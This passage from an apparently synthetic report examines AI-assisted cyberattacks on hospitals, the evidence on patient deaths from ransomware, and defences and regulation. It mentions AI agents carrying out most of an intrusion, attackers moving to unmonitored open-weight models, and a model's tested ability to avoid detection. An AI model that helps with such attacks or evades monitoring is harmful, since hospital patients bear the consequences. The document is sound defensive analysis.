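The number of published reports can therefore rise while the number of attacks stays level. At the pace up to mid-November, 2026 would end with about 200 reports, compared with 80 in 2025. If there were 2,000 attacks using AI in each year, and the share described in published reports rose from 4% to 10%, the number of reports would increase by the same amount.

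Part of the growth probably comes from greater attention, since security firms now look for AI in attacks and reports about it attract readers and customers. Attention probably doesn't explain all of the growth, because agents also became much more capable during the period. The ledger doesn't show how much each cause contributed.

Like the JadePuffer case, most entries lack a second independent publisher. Only 57 have two or more, while 201 have one and the other 31 are known only through an incident database. Many news articles about one attack can all depend on a single firm's findings.

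The ledger's headline figures do not separate healthcare from other sectors, but the AI Incident Database's *Healthcare organizations* page lists four incidents that harmed such organisations. Only two involve break-ins: the attacks in Argentina and an entry that includes GTG-2002, the extortion case reported by Anthropic. In the third, criminals who imitated executives' voices took about $4.83 million from a Missouri hospital system. The fourth concerns a consulting firm's report with false citations.

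The count of two attacks on healthcare that used AI is certainly too low. The page groups many victims into one incident, and the Argentine entry alone covers at least 15 organisations. The count also depends on what people publish and how editors label it. Hospitals that never learned how an intruder wrote the code could not report that a model was involved.

### Acceleration or transformation

SentinelLABS argues that language models speed up ransomware operations without fundamentally changing them. In its analysis of events up to December 2025, it found gains in speed, volume and the number of languages criminals could work in, but no new category of attack.

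Most of the examples are ordinary office tasks done for criminal purposes. A model can write a convincing message in the victim's language or find the invoices among thousands of stolen files in Turkish or German. One ransomware service, Global Group, advertised a chat tool that adapts the negotiation to the victim's revenue. The group's attacks have disproportionately hit healthcare, among other sectors.

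SentinelLABS also warns that a few striking cases can give a distorted picture of how attackers use models. Nearly all the evidence comes from AI companies and, more rarely, from victims who find traces. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* describes independent researchers who, in 2025, did not believe that agents could do what Anthropic reported they had done in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign. The researchers also had little detail to check, and only a few of the dozens of attacks had succeeded.

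The attacks of 2026 mostly used known techniques, consistent with SentinelLABS's assessment. Clark found nothing new or sophisticated in the individual steps of JadePuffer's first attack. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told WIRED that the four groups had used no new exploits and had taken advantage of preventable security problems. Google's case of a previously unknown flaw, which it believes a model helped to find, is an exception.

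The same attacks make it harder to argue that little else has changed. Investigators have now recovered agents' session records in several unrelated cases, which makes it less reasonable than it was in 2025 to doubt that agents can run most of an attack. The small number of cases is also less of a concern than it was, although the cases still come from a biased sample.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what would count as a transformation. If it requires new methods of attack, there is little evidence of one. If it includes a large change in who can attack and how many victims they can reach, the evidence is considerably stronger. A simple calculation shows how familiar methods could have very different effects:

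$$\text{organisations attacked} = \frac{\text{hours of human work available}}{\text{human hours per organisation}}$$

If attacking an organisation takes 40 hours of human work, a group with 400 hours can attack 10. If an agent reduces that work to 4 hours, the group can attack 100 with the same methods. These numbers are invented, and no published case measures how much time agents really save. But a tenfold increase would matter to a small hospital that criminals had previously ignored because attacking it was not worth their time.

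SentinelLABS expected the most skilled criminals to move to open-weight models on their own machines, where no AI company could watch them. The groups that CrowdStrike examined in October mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek's open-weight models, and almost always chose older versions. The move may have been slower than SentinelLABS expected, or investigators may not yet have found the groups that have moved.

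## What cyberattacks do to hospitals and patients

Investigators can recover an attacker's code, and sometimes an AI agent's session records, but these don't show what happened to patients. Evidence about patients comes from hospital case reports, insurance claims, ambulance records and staff accounts. Nearly all of it concerns cyberattacks in general rather than those involving language models specifically.

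### What stops working

On July 19, 2024, a faulty software update from CrowdStrike accidentally caused an international outage, which gave a rough idea of how heavily hospitals rely on networked computers. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. Of the nearly 1,100 online services they examined, 239 had a direct role in patient care.

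The broadest collection of evidence on deliberate attacks comes from Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*. They reviewed 59 studies from 13 countries, searched Reddit for posts by patients and staff, and listed 316 harms, 184 of them from the posts. They checked that the posts were relevant but could not confirm the events described, so the list shows possible harms but can't be used to estimate how often they occur.

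| System | What staff lose | What they do instead | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Medication lists, allergies and past treatment | Write notes and orders on paper | A patient gets a drug that is dangerous for them |
| Laboratory | Electronic orders and results | Track specimens and report results by hand | Results arrive late or under the wrong name |
| Imaging | Earlier scans, and sometimes new ones | Postpone procedures or transfer patients | Surgeons miss an injury or operate in the wrong place |
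| Pharmacy | Prescribing, dosing and dispensing systems | Work out doses from memory or paper | Patients get the wrong dose or wait for pain relief |
| Scheduling | Lists of who is due and how to reach them | Treat whoever arrives | Patients who need follow-up go unnoticed |

Hospitals call these periods downtime and have paper procedures for them, but these lack software's automatic checks. One study in the review found that if staff missed an allergy at admission, they were unlikely to catch it later on the ward. Junior doctors who had trained entirely on digital systems struggled with the switch to paper.

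A laboratory may still be able to test blood but have no quick way to send the result to the ward. One clinician on Reddit described a four-hour delay for troponin, a blood test that helps to diagnose heart attacks.

Cancer treatment is particularly vulnerable because drug orders, radiation machines and records of earlier doses all depend on software. After one attack that Straw and colleagues describe, outpatient visits fell by 41% and visits for drug infusions by 63%. Doctors had to ration chemotherapy, giving priority to patients whose organs were in danger or whose pain was getting worse. Interrupting a course of radiation can give tumour cells time to grow back.

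An attack on a supplier may disrupt patient care. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a paper on security in radiology and radiation therapy, describes attacks on a radiotherapy company whose cloud storage served more than 40 healthcare systems. One of them, Yale New Haven Health, had more than 200 cancer patients it could not treat for over a week, so it sent patients to nearby hospitals.

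Attacks can also disable telephones, pagers and electronic door locks. Nurses on one ward gave patients bells and whistles to call for help because the call alarms had failed. Some staff wrote on Reddit that patients had died while colleagues were trying to reach a doctor, but nobody has verified these accounts.

### Harm from stolen data

When attackers only copy records, care can continue, but patients may face blackmail or exposure. Straw and colleagues cite two severe examples. Attackers who broke into Lehigh Valley Health Network in the United States published photographs of breast cancer patients undressed from the waist up. In Finland, a hacker stole therapy notes from the psychotherapy provider Vastaamo and blackmailed the patients, which contributed to one patient's suicide. Other patients have avoided therapy because they feared a breach.

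Data breaches may affect medical care indirectly. Security Magazine's *Ransomware, Data Breaches Leading to Increase in Fatal Heart Attacks at Hospitals?* summarises a study that found higher death rates among heart attack patients in the months and years after a hospital data breach. The study attributed the rise to the security changes hospitals made afterwards, not to the hackers. Extra login steps, for example, could slow staff in an emergency. This explanation is plausible, but hospitals that suffer breaches may differ from others in ways that also affect care.

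Many ransomware attacks both expose data and disrupt care, since criminals can steal the data before they encrypt it. The two harms still need separate counts because the number of records stolen is a poor measure of how many patients missed treatment. A small hospital can lose every system in an attack that exposes few records.

### How often attacks disrupt care

*Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) documents 374 ransomware attacks on American healthcare providers from 2016 to 2021. The researchers combined a security company's records with the government's register of data breaches, then searched news reports and public statements for signs of disruption. The annual number of attacks rose from 43 to 91, and the attacks exposed the health information of nearly 42 million people.

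There was evidence that 166 of the attacks, or 44.4%, disrupted care. Electronic systems went down in 156 attacks, providers delayed or cancelled scheduled care in 38, and hospitals diverted ambulances in 16. Disruption lasted an average of 15.8 days in the 99 attacks for which its length was known.

The 44.4% figure for attacks that affected care covers clinics, dental practices and pharmacies as well as hospitals, and more than half of the attacks affected clinics. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* reports that nearly 75% of attacks on hospitals affected care.

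Both figures could be too low, because the researchers could count only disruptions that had been made public. They could also be too high. More than a fifth of the attacks were missing from the government register, and the researchers probably missed others altogether. Those attacks were likely less disruptive, so counting them would lower the share that caused disruption.

### Deaths among patients already in hospital

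*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) linked the same database to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. The number of patients a hospital treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in the hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. The Marginal Revolution blog post *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026) reproduces the main results.

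The researchers concentrated on patients admitted before the attack because the attack had no effect on whether they were admitted. During an attack, ambulances take some people elsewhere, so the new arrivals may be sicker or healthier than usual.

The calculation compares two gaps in death rates:

$$\text{effect} = (E_a - D_a) - (E_c - D_c)$$

E is the death rate among patients who were in hospital on the day the attack began, and D is the rate among patients from the previous five weeks whose stays had already ended. The letters a and c stand for attacked and comparison hospitals. Patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those whose stays have ended, so E tends to be higher than D even without an attack. Subtracting the gap between E and D at the comparison hospitals from the gap at the attacked hospitals removes this effect.

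The article's appendix gives 27.7 deaths per 1,000 admissions at the comparison hospitals and 39.5 at the attacked ones, a difference of 11.8. Adjusting for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other factors raised the difference to 12.7.

Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay used two comparison groups. One was similar hospitals in the same state but a different hospital region, and the other was hospitals attacked at least five weeks later.

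| Comparison group | Average deaths per 1,000 | Extra deaths per 1,000 | Relative rise | Approximate 95% range for extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar hospitals in the same state | 37.4 | 12.7 | 34% | 4.1 to 21.3 |
| Hospitals attacked later | 36.4 | 14.0 | 38% | 5.2 to 22.8 |

An attack causes an estimated 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients in the hospital when it begins, or roughly one for every 75. Compared with the average for all admissions in the study, that raises deaths from about 37 to about 50 per 1,000, an increase of 34% to 38%. The relative increase was somewhat smaller for patients in the hospital when an attack began, because their death rate would have been above average even without it. This does not change the estimate of extra deaths.

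Straw and colleagues report that the article estimates that attacks killed 69 to 76 Medicare patients over the six years, or about one a month. Dividing these totals by the two estimated rates of extra deaths suggests that about 5,400 Medicare patients were in the attacked hospitals when the attacks began.

### Other explanations for the deaths

A steady difference between attacked hospitals and others, such as a higher death rate, largely cancels out because it affects both E and D at an attacked hospital. This matters because attackers might pick hospitals where more patients die anyway. The attacked hospitals were busier than the similar hospitals in the same state and had a slightly higher death rate in 2019, 3.1% against 2.7%. The second comparison group also helps address this problem, since attackers eventually chose those hospitals too.

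The researchers found that a hospital's admissions, revenue and death rates in one week did not predict an attack in the next, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that hospitals were already going through a bad period when they were attacked. The estimate also barely changes as the researchers add information about the patients, which makes it less likely that an unmeasured difference between patients explains the result.

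Excluding the two largest attacks lowers the estimates only slightly, to 11.5 and 12.6 extra deaths per 1,000, which suggests that those attacks don't account for the whole effect. The evidence is weaker with fewer patients, though, and the first of these estimates is no longer statistically significant.

An earlier draft of *Hacked to Pieces?*, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, shows a larger rise in deaths in the 31 attacks for which news coverage mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care, as we would expect if the disruption caused the deaths. The rise was also larger among Black patients.

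The draft, however, found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. This may be because attacks hastened the deaths of some patients who were already close to dying, or kept some in hospital who would otherwise have died shortly after leaving. The effect on 30-day deaths may also have been too small to detect. The draft's main comparison, which used a broader group of hospitals in the same state, gave only 7.7 extra deaths per 1,000. The final article's figures supersede that estimate, but the change suggests that the size of the effect depends partly on which hospitals are used for comparison.

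Medicare claims record that a patient died, but not which missing scan or delayed drug contributed to the death. They also leave out most younger patients, and the study covers only American hospitals up to 2021. McDill (2026) reports in *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks* that Neprash is leading another project on rural hospitals and hospitals that serve many poor patients.

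Some other studies have found no rise in deaths. One examined WannaCry, which infected more than 80 British hospitals in 2017, but that attack was over in less than a day. Another compared a hospital's death rates in years with and without an attack. A yearly average can easily hide a short crisis: if deaths rose by 34% for three weeks, the rate for the year would rise by only

$$34\% \times \frac{3}{52} \approx 2\%$$

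### Neighbouring hospitals

Patients who can't use one hospital usually go to another. McGlave and colleagues found that emergency visits fell sharply at attacked hospitals but did not change across the surrounding region, so neighbouring hospitals must have absorbed nearly all of the lost visits. About 4% of US hospitals suffered a ransomware attack during the six years studied, but a quarter of hospital regions were affected by one.

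Abouk and Powell (2024) measured the same shift in California in *Ransomware Attacks, ED Visits and Inpatient Admissions in Targeted and Nearby Hospitals*, using eight attacks that disrupted 15 hospitals. Gotkine reports for HealthDay, in *Drop in ED Visits, Admissions Seen in Hospitals Targeted by Ransomware* (2024), that emergency visits were down 16.2% at the attacked hospitals in the second week and up 7.1% at nearby hospitals in the third.

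In *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied a single ransomware attack, which hit a San Diego health system in May 2021 and disrupted it for four weeks. The system had four hospitals and more than 1,300 beds. The table gives figures for two nearby emergency departments that belonged to another system.

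| Measure | Four weeks before | Four weeks of the attack | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average daily visits | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Median wait for a treatment area | 21 minutes | 31 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |

The departments still gave suspected stroke patients a brain scan about as quickly as before, 18 minutes after arrival compared with 19.

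Visits were still above their earlier level a month after the attacked system recovered, so part of the increase may have had another cause, such as patients returning to hospitals as the pandemic eased. The study had no comparison group that could separate the attack's effect from other causes.

Pham, Loo and colleagues studied cardiac arrests at hospitals next to an attacked hospital system. Their most striking result, as reported by Straw and colleagues, was that survival with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% among people whose hearts stopped outside hospital. The fall is alarming, but its true size is very uncertain because such cases are uncommon, and one survivor among 22 patients would give a rate of 4.5%.

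The Medicare study found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals. The two results are compatible because the Medicare analysis covered patients already admitted to those hospitals, not emergencies arriving during the attack. Harm to the patients it covered also remains possible, because the estimate for the nearest neighbour was 0.3 extra deaths per 1,000, with an approximate range from 8.7 fewer to 9.3 more.

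When ransomware hits a rural hospital, there may be no other hospital nearby. *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack?* (2024) found that admissions fell by 14.7% at attacked rural hospitals in the first week, similar to the 16.9% fall at urban ones. But the travel time and distance to the closest hospital still working normally were four to seven times as great for the rural hospitals.

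### Change Healthcare, Synnovis and Brockton

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims and payments between American hospitals, pharmacies and insurers. When ransomware hit it in February 2024, providers whose own computers were working could still lose services they needed. *Ransomware Attacks and Data Breaches in US Health Care Systems* (Jiang, Ross and Bai, 2025) reports that the attack disrupted care across the country and cost $2.4 billion to deal with. Its figure of 100 million people whose health information was compromised was an early count.

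The public ledger *AI Hacking Incidents* has no report from 2024 of AI doing any of the work in an attack, and the AI Incident Database's page on healthcare organisations does not list Change Healthcare. Neither record gives any reason to think that a language model was involved in the 2024 attack on the company.

In 2024, a ransomware attack stopped much of the blood and tissue testing that Synnovis does for hospitals in London. The hospitals need these tests to give transfusions and perform many operations safely. Straw and colleagues cite reports of 170 incidents of patient harm from cancelled transfusions and surgery, and one confirmed death.

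The Medicare estimate suggests that dozens of people died because of attacks but can't identify any of them, while the Synnovis case involves the death of a particular patient. Other deaths may have gone unrecognised, since staff often report harm through the same computers that an attack disables. The two public records do not link a language model to this attack either.

Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts lost many of its systems on April 6, 2026. It diverted ambulances, switched to paper records and closed its pharmacies, as Sudborough reports in *Ambulances diverted after cyberattack hits Mass. hospital*. It also cancelled the next day's chemotherapy infusions and told patients to call the cancer centre to rebook.

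The attack only partly disrupted Brockton Hospital. *Massachusetts hospital hampered by cyberattack* (Southwick, 2026) reports that the emergency room stayed open and surgery went ahead as planned. Security Boulevard's *Brockton Hospital Cyberattack Keeps Downtime Procedures in Place as Recovery Continues* (2026) later reported that the hospital expected to keep working on paper for another two weeks, with possible delays to tests and no access to the patient website. The hospital's first statement referred only to "a cybersecurity incident", and the AI Incident Database's healthcare page does not include the attack. There is no basis for attributing it to a language model.

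A larger system had a shorter disruption that autumn. On October 26, an attack hit the University of New Mexico's health system, which has the state's only burn unit, children's hospital and top-level trauma centre. Greig (2026) reports in *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack* that the system diverted ambulances for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgery and appointments for the rest of the day. Staff received an alert to unplug all desktop computers, so some of the disruption came from the hospital's effort to contain the attack. EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) adds that the incident involved a claimed theft of patient and employee data.

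Smaller hospitals had more trouble. DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) describes a hospital that had to replace its computers and network and sent critical patients elsewhere in the meantime. DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026) reports that the hospital began diverting ambulances on November 9 and also postponed elective care.

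Monadnock was still diverting ambulances more than three weeks later, according to EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026). By then a second hospital, Cheshire Medical Center, had asked crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when it was safe. The AI Incident Database's healthcare page lists none of these three incidents.

### What the figures say about language models

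The Medicare study ends in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared, so its estimates describe the harm attackers did without today's models. They are still useful for judging how much harm an additional attack might do. McGlave and colleagues counted 74 attacks on hospitals. If the final article covers about the same number, its estimate of 69 to 76 deaths amounts to roughly one Medicare patient's death per attack. This average covers very different attacks, some of which caused little disruption while others affected many hospitals at once.

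The number of deaths that models add is a different quantity:

$$\text{deaths added by models} = N_1 d_1 - N_0 d_0$$

Here N is the number of disruptive attacks on hospitals in a year and d is the average number of deaths per attack. The subscript 1 stands for the world as it is, and 0 for the same world without language models. The hospital studies give a rough value for d before models were in use, but no value for N<sub>0</sub> today, because nobody can observe which attacks would have happened anyway.

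Suppose hospitals suffer 25 attacks in a year, each causing one death. If criminals would have carried out only 20 of them without language models, the models added five deaths. If criminals would have carried out all 25 with older tools and the same results, the models added none, even if a model wrote the code for every attack. Models could also add deaths without adding attacks, for example by helping criminals disable more of a hospital's systems or destroy its backups.

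The mortality estimates for ransomware also don't apply to every attack on a healthcare provider. Theft was the reported harm in the two known sets of break-ins where attackers used AI agents against providers, the Argentine attacks and the GTG-2002 extortion case. To estimate how much language models contribute to patient harm, researchers would need to know how attackers worked in many hospital attacks, including those without AI, and what happened to the patients in each.

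## What limits the damage when a model complies

Malicious code can't harm a patient until it reaches a system that the patient's care depends on. The harm then depends on how far the attack spreads and how well staff can work without computers. Most of a hospital's defences work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the code.

| Measure | What it interrupts | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
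| Patching | Break-ins and movement between machines through known flaws | Stolen passwords and unknown flaws |
| Stronger logins | Use of a stolen password | Software flaws, and staff whom an attacker deceives |
| Separated networks | Spread from one part of the hospital to another | Damage within the part the attacker has reached |
| Offline backups | Permanent loss of data | Theft, and the time it takes to restore systems |
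| Rehearsed work without computers | Harm to patients while systems are down | The attack itself |

Several imperfect barriers can add up to a strong defence. If an attack must get past three independent barriers, its chance of success is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3$$

where each p is the chance of getting past one barrier. If each is 30%, the attack succeeds 2.7% of the time. Real barriers are less independent than this. An attacker with an administrator's password may be able to cross between networks, switch off monitoring and delete backups.

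### Patching

Patching, which means installing a developer's repair for a flaw, would have blocked the routes used by WannaCry and JadePuffer, though the attackers might have found others. WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware attack, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had repaired about two months earlier. It affected about 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals and some other health services. Fewer than half of those 80 were infected, and the rest were disrupted for other reasons, such as shutting down systems as a precaution. Britain's National Audit Office concluded that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with fairly simple steps. An update would also have closed JadePuffer's way into its first server.

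Hospitals never close, so restarting a system can interrupt care. Staff often can't update a scanner or an infusion pump until its manufacturer approves the change, and manufacturers eventually stop supporting old models. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Enabled Attacks Will be a Top Concern for 2026* (2026) reports that Health-ISAC, a nonprofit that tracks threats to the health sector, wants hospitals to apply "compensating controls" to ageing devices immediately. As a substitute for repairing an old scanner, a hospital might allow it to exchange data only with the image archive.

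Hospitals also need to know what equipment they have, since they can't update a server they've forgotten about. *Cyber Safety Is Patient Safety* (2026) recommends voluntary practices including an equipment inventory, patching, stronger logins and incident planning. It comes from ASPR, the part of the US Department of Health and Human Services that coordinates the health sector's defences.

Models make slow patching more dangerous. AHA, the American Hospital Association, warns that AI helps criminals find flaws and write code to exploit them more quickly, so they can "hack before we patch". A hospital is exposed for

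$$\text{days exposed} = T_{\text{patch}} - T_{\text{exploit}}$$

where both times start when the flaw becomes public. Suppose that a hospital takes 60 days to install an update. If attackers need 40 days to build an exploit, the hospital is exposed for 20 days. If a model helps them do it in 5, the hospital is exposed for 55 days, even though its own staff are no slower than before.

### Stronger logins

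Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from a phone or a physical key. In 2023, Microsoft researchers estimated that it reduced the risk of a break-in by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had leaked. If attackers would otherwise have got into 1,000 such accounts, they would still get into about 14. The study covered Microsoft's business accounts, not hospital systems, and Microsoft sells login products, but even a much smaller effect would be worth having.

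A single security gap can lead to serious damage, as the attack on Change Healthcare shows. The head of its parent company told Congress in 2024 that the criminals had used stolen login details on a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication.

Clinicians may log in dozens of times a shift, on shared computers and sometimes in an emergency. If a second login step takes 15 seconds, someone who logs in 40 times a day would spend ten minutes on it. Hospitals can reduce the burden by letting staff tap a badge at the bedside and asking for more proof of identity when someone connects from outside. Some older systems can't use a second factor.

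Attackers can also deceive the people who manage logins. The American Hospital Association describes criminals who use AI to imitate an executive's voice, call the IT help desk and ask for a new password. The login system then lets the attacker in because the password is valid. Help desk staff can block this by calling the executive back on a number they already have.

### Separated networks

If a hospital uses segmentation, which means dividing its network into sections and restricting traffic between them, an intruder who takes over a receptionist's computer can't automatically reach the scanners. Segmentation matters most for devices that the hospital can't update.

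Some of the best evidence that dividing a network into segments limits damage comes from the ransomware attack on Ireland's public health service in May 2021. A review by the consulting firm PwC found that the attackers had already been inside its systems for eight weeks. The national health network was largely undivided, which made it easier for them to move from one organisation to another. The review explains how one infected workstation could lead to a national crisis, but it can't establish how much damage segmentation would have prevented.

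Hospital networks are hard to segment because their systems need to exchange data. A scanner sends images to an archive that doctors open from the wards, and the laboratory sends results to the patient's record. Each permitted connection is a possible route for an attacker. A wrongly blocked connection can delay a result, so engineers have to map the traffic before they restrict it. A small hospital may not employ anyone who can do that.

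### Offline backups

An offline backup is a copy that an attacker can't reach through the network. Backups connected to the network are less safe because an intruder may delete or infect them before encrypting the original files, as the French-speaking hacktivist in Anthropic's records did to one victim. After a wiper attack, an offline backup may be the only copy of its data that a hospital has left.

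Recovery is slow even with backups. The criminals in the Irish attack gave the health service a free decryption key within a week, but restoring all the servers still took until September. PwC judged that recovery would very probably have taken much longer without the key. A hospital that restores 20 servers a day needs 50 days to restore 1,000, and it has to check that each backup is clean.

Storing backups costs money, but testing them is often harder. A hospital can't know that its backups work until it has tried to restore from them, which takes staff time and spare machines. It also has to decide which systems to restore first. The patient record system may be the most urgent, but staff can't open it until the login system is running.

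### Rehearsed work without computers

The American Hospital Association tells hospitals to plan for 30 days or longer without critical technology, including technology from outside suppliers. This is about twice the average disruption of 15.8 days in American attacks from 2016 to 2021. The average is a poor basis for planning because some disruptions last much longer.

According to the AHA, hospital leaders tend to treat this planning as the IT department's job, although many of the questions are clinical. Doctors have to decide how they would diagnose a stroke without the image archive, or continue a course of radiation if the machines were offline for a month.

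*Healthcare sector faces persistent supply-chain security, identity management challenges* (Geller, 2026) describes a report that recommends doctors and nurses train for cyberattacks as firefighters train for major fires, even if they expect attacks to be rare. The direct evidence for such drills is weaker than the evidence for stronger logins, and consists mostly of accounts from hospitals that struggled, such as those whose junior doctors had never worked on paper. Drills also take clinicians away from patients, and a one-hour exercise can't reproduce the exhaustion of a third week without computers.

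Plans need to cover suppliers because hospitals can lose services when a supplier is attacked. The American Hospital Association (AHA) says that more than 80% of stolen health records came from suppliers, insurers and other organisations outside hospitals. The AHA represents hospitals, so it has a reason to emphasise this, and a few enormous breaches such as Change Healthcare's dominate any count of records. The figure also measures stolen records, so it doesn't show what share of disruptive attacks begin with a supplier.

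### When attacks are faster and the code is new

Traditional antivirus software looks for signatures, which are patterns from malicious programs that investigators have already seen. This works when many victims receive the same program. If a model writes a new program for each victim, there may be no earlier copy to match. Common security tools did not recognise JadePuffer's EncForge, for example, although nobody knows whether a model wrote it.

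Security software can watch for harmful behaviour even when the code is new. Ransomware has to change large numbers of files, and a thief has to send data out of the network. The software can also flag a receptionist's account that connects to a hundred servers at night.

Monitoring for suspicious behaviour produces false alarms, because a backup program also reads thousands of files and an administrator may connect to many servers while installing updates. Attackers can look normal by working slowly or using the hospital's own tools. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was barely better than its predecessor at avoiding detection, so behaviour remains a useful signal even against a strong model.

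An alarm also has to lead to action before the attack finishes. If ransomware encrypts files at a steady rate r, then

$$\text{files lost} = r \times (t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{respond}})$$

Suppose ransomware encrypts 1,000 files a minute and the hospital's security software detects it after two minutes. If the person on call needs another 30 minutes to disconnect the machine, the hospital loses 32,000 files. If the software disconnects it automatically within 30 seconds, the hospital loses at most 2,500.

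Automatic disconnection is risky in a hospital because a false alarm could cut off a system that a patient needs. A reasonable compromise is to let software isolate office computers immediately but require a person's approval before it disconnects an intensive care monitor or the main patient record. The hospital then needs someone available at all hours to give that approval, which many small hospitals can't afford.

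### Defenders' use of models

Defenders can use the same model capabilities as attackers. A model can search a hospital's software for flaws, or read thousands of alarms and pick out the ones that need attention. AHA reports that healthcare organisations already use AI to find weaknesses deep in their systems.

The best-known effort is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 after deciding not to release Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners, mostly large technology and security companies. Awesome Capital's *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026), which reposts an article from the trade publication Becker's, reports that Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations on June 2, including some in healthcare. Health system leaders said they were encouraged, but they spoke within two days of the expansion,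 too soon for it to have made their hospitals measurably safer.

Hospitals outside the project can still benefit when a partner finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, because every hospital that installs the developer's repair is safer. Old medical devices get these repairs late or never. More discoveries also mean more updates to install. If a hospital can test and install 20 updates a month and developers release 30 that it needs, its backlog grows by 10 a month. Finding flaws faster helps such a hospital only if it can also test and install updates faster.

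The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Bolsters Protections for Americans’ Access to Healthcare Through Strengthening Cybersecurity* (2024) describes UPGRADE, a US government research programme that planned to invest more than $50 million in tools to help IT teams defend hospitals, with a focus on automated patching.

Anthropic announced in June that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days when they used Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models of similar ability, according to SC Media. The company calls this a safety measure, and it could help investigators trace misuse. But a hospital's logs can contain patients' names, so a hospital that gives its logs to these models would need to remove the names first or check that its privacy obligations allow Anthropic to keep the data.

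Britain's AI minister, Narayan, announced in October that the government would use frontier AI to strengthen its own cyber defences (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). It also plans a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents.

### Small budgets and free help

The hospitals that most need these measures are often the least able to pay for them. The Rural Health Information Hub notes that rural hospitals often rely on older systems, miss updates and manage passwords poorly. Criminals may see them as easy targets, or as a way into a larger hospital group. *How Medicaid cuts could worsen cybersecurity at rural hospitals* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025) reports that two US senators warned that federal health cuts would force more than 330 financially vulnerable rural hospitals into "impossible choices".

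Free cybersecurity help reaches only some small and rural hospitals. In June 2024, the White House arranged for Microsoft and Google to assist them. Becker's Hospital Review's *Few rural hospitals are using free cybersecurity help, White House says* reports that about 350 of 1,800, or 19%, had used the offer by early September. Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative* later reported that more than 700 had joined Microsoft's programme in about its first 18 months. Microsoft offers help such as assessments and training, but a hospital that learns its servers are outdated still has to replace them.

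The White House and HHS launched another programme in October, a pilot called Project Lifeline 250 that could produce lessons for protecting healthcare nationwide, according to *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals* (Geller, 2026).

### Security rules in late 2026

American hospitals must follow the Security Rule under HIPAA, the main US health privacy law. The current rule divides its measures into "required" and "addressable". A hospital may skip an addressable measure if it documents why the measure isn't reasonable for it and adopts a suitable alternative where it can.

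In January 2025, HHS proposed the largest revision of the HIPAA Security Rule in more than a decade. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* explains that the proposal would abolish the distinction between "required" and "addressable" safeguards and require multi-factor authentication, a technology inventory and a network map. Digital Health Insights (2026) adds that separated networks, encryption and vulnerability scans would also become mandatory, with limited exceptions. The proposal would also require procedures for restoring critical systems within 72 hours, which the Irish health service could not have come close to doing after its 2021 ransomware attack.

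None of this is in force. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that HHS moved the expected date of the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The law firm takes the new date as a sign that HHS still intends to finish at least part of the rule, but the date is only a projection.

Industry groups had objected to the cost. Companies that make patient-record software made a narrower complaint in the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). The proposed rule would require encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any, so a company couldn't be sure whether its product complied. But a rule that named today's standards could soon be out of date.

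The delay leaves much of the protection voluntary. HHS could also make security measures a condition of Medicare payments to hospitals, though the think tank FDD (2026) points out that the agency in charge of Medicare doesn't oversee every healthcare organisation. Requirements without funding could themselves harm patients, because a poor hospital might have to choose between a new firewall and a nurse.

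The European Commission published an action plan for hospitals and other healthcare providers in January 2025. It proposed a support centre within the EU's cybersecurity agency, an early warning service, a rapid response service, and vouchers to help smaller providers pay for security. The plan itself imposes no duties on hospitals. Their duties come mainly from NIS2, an EU directive that requires many healthcare providers to manage cyber risks and to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours.

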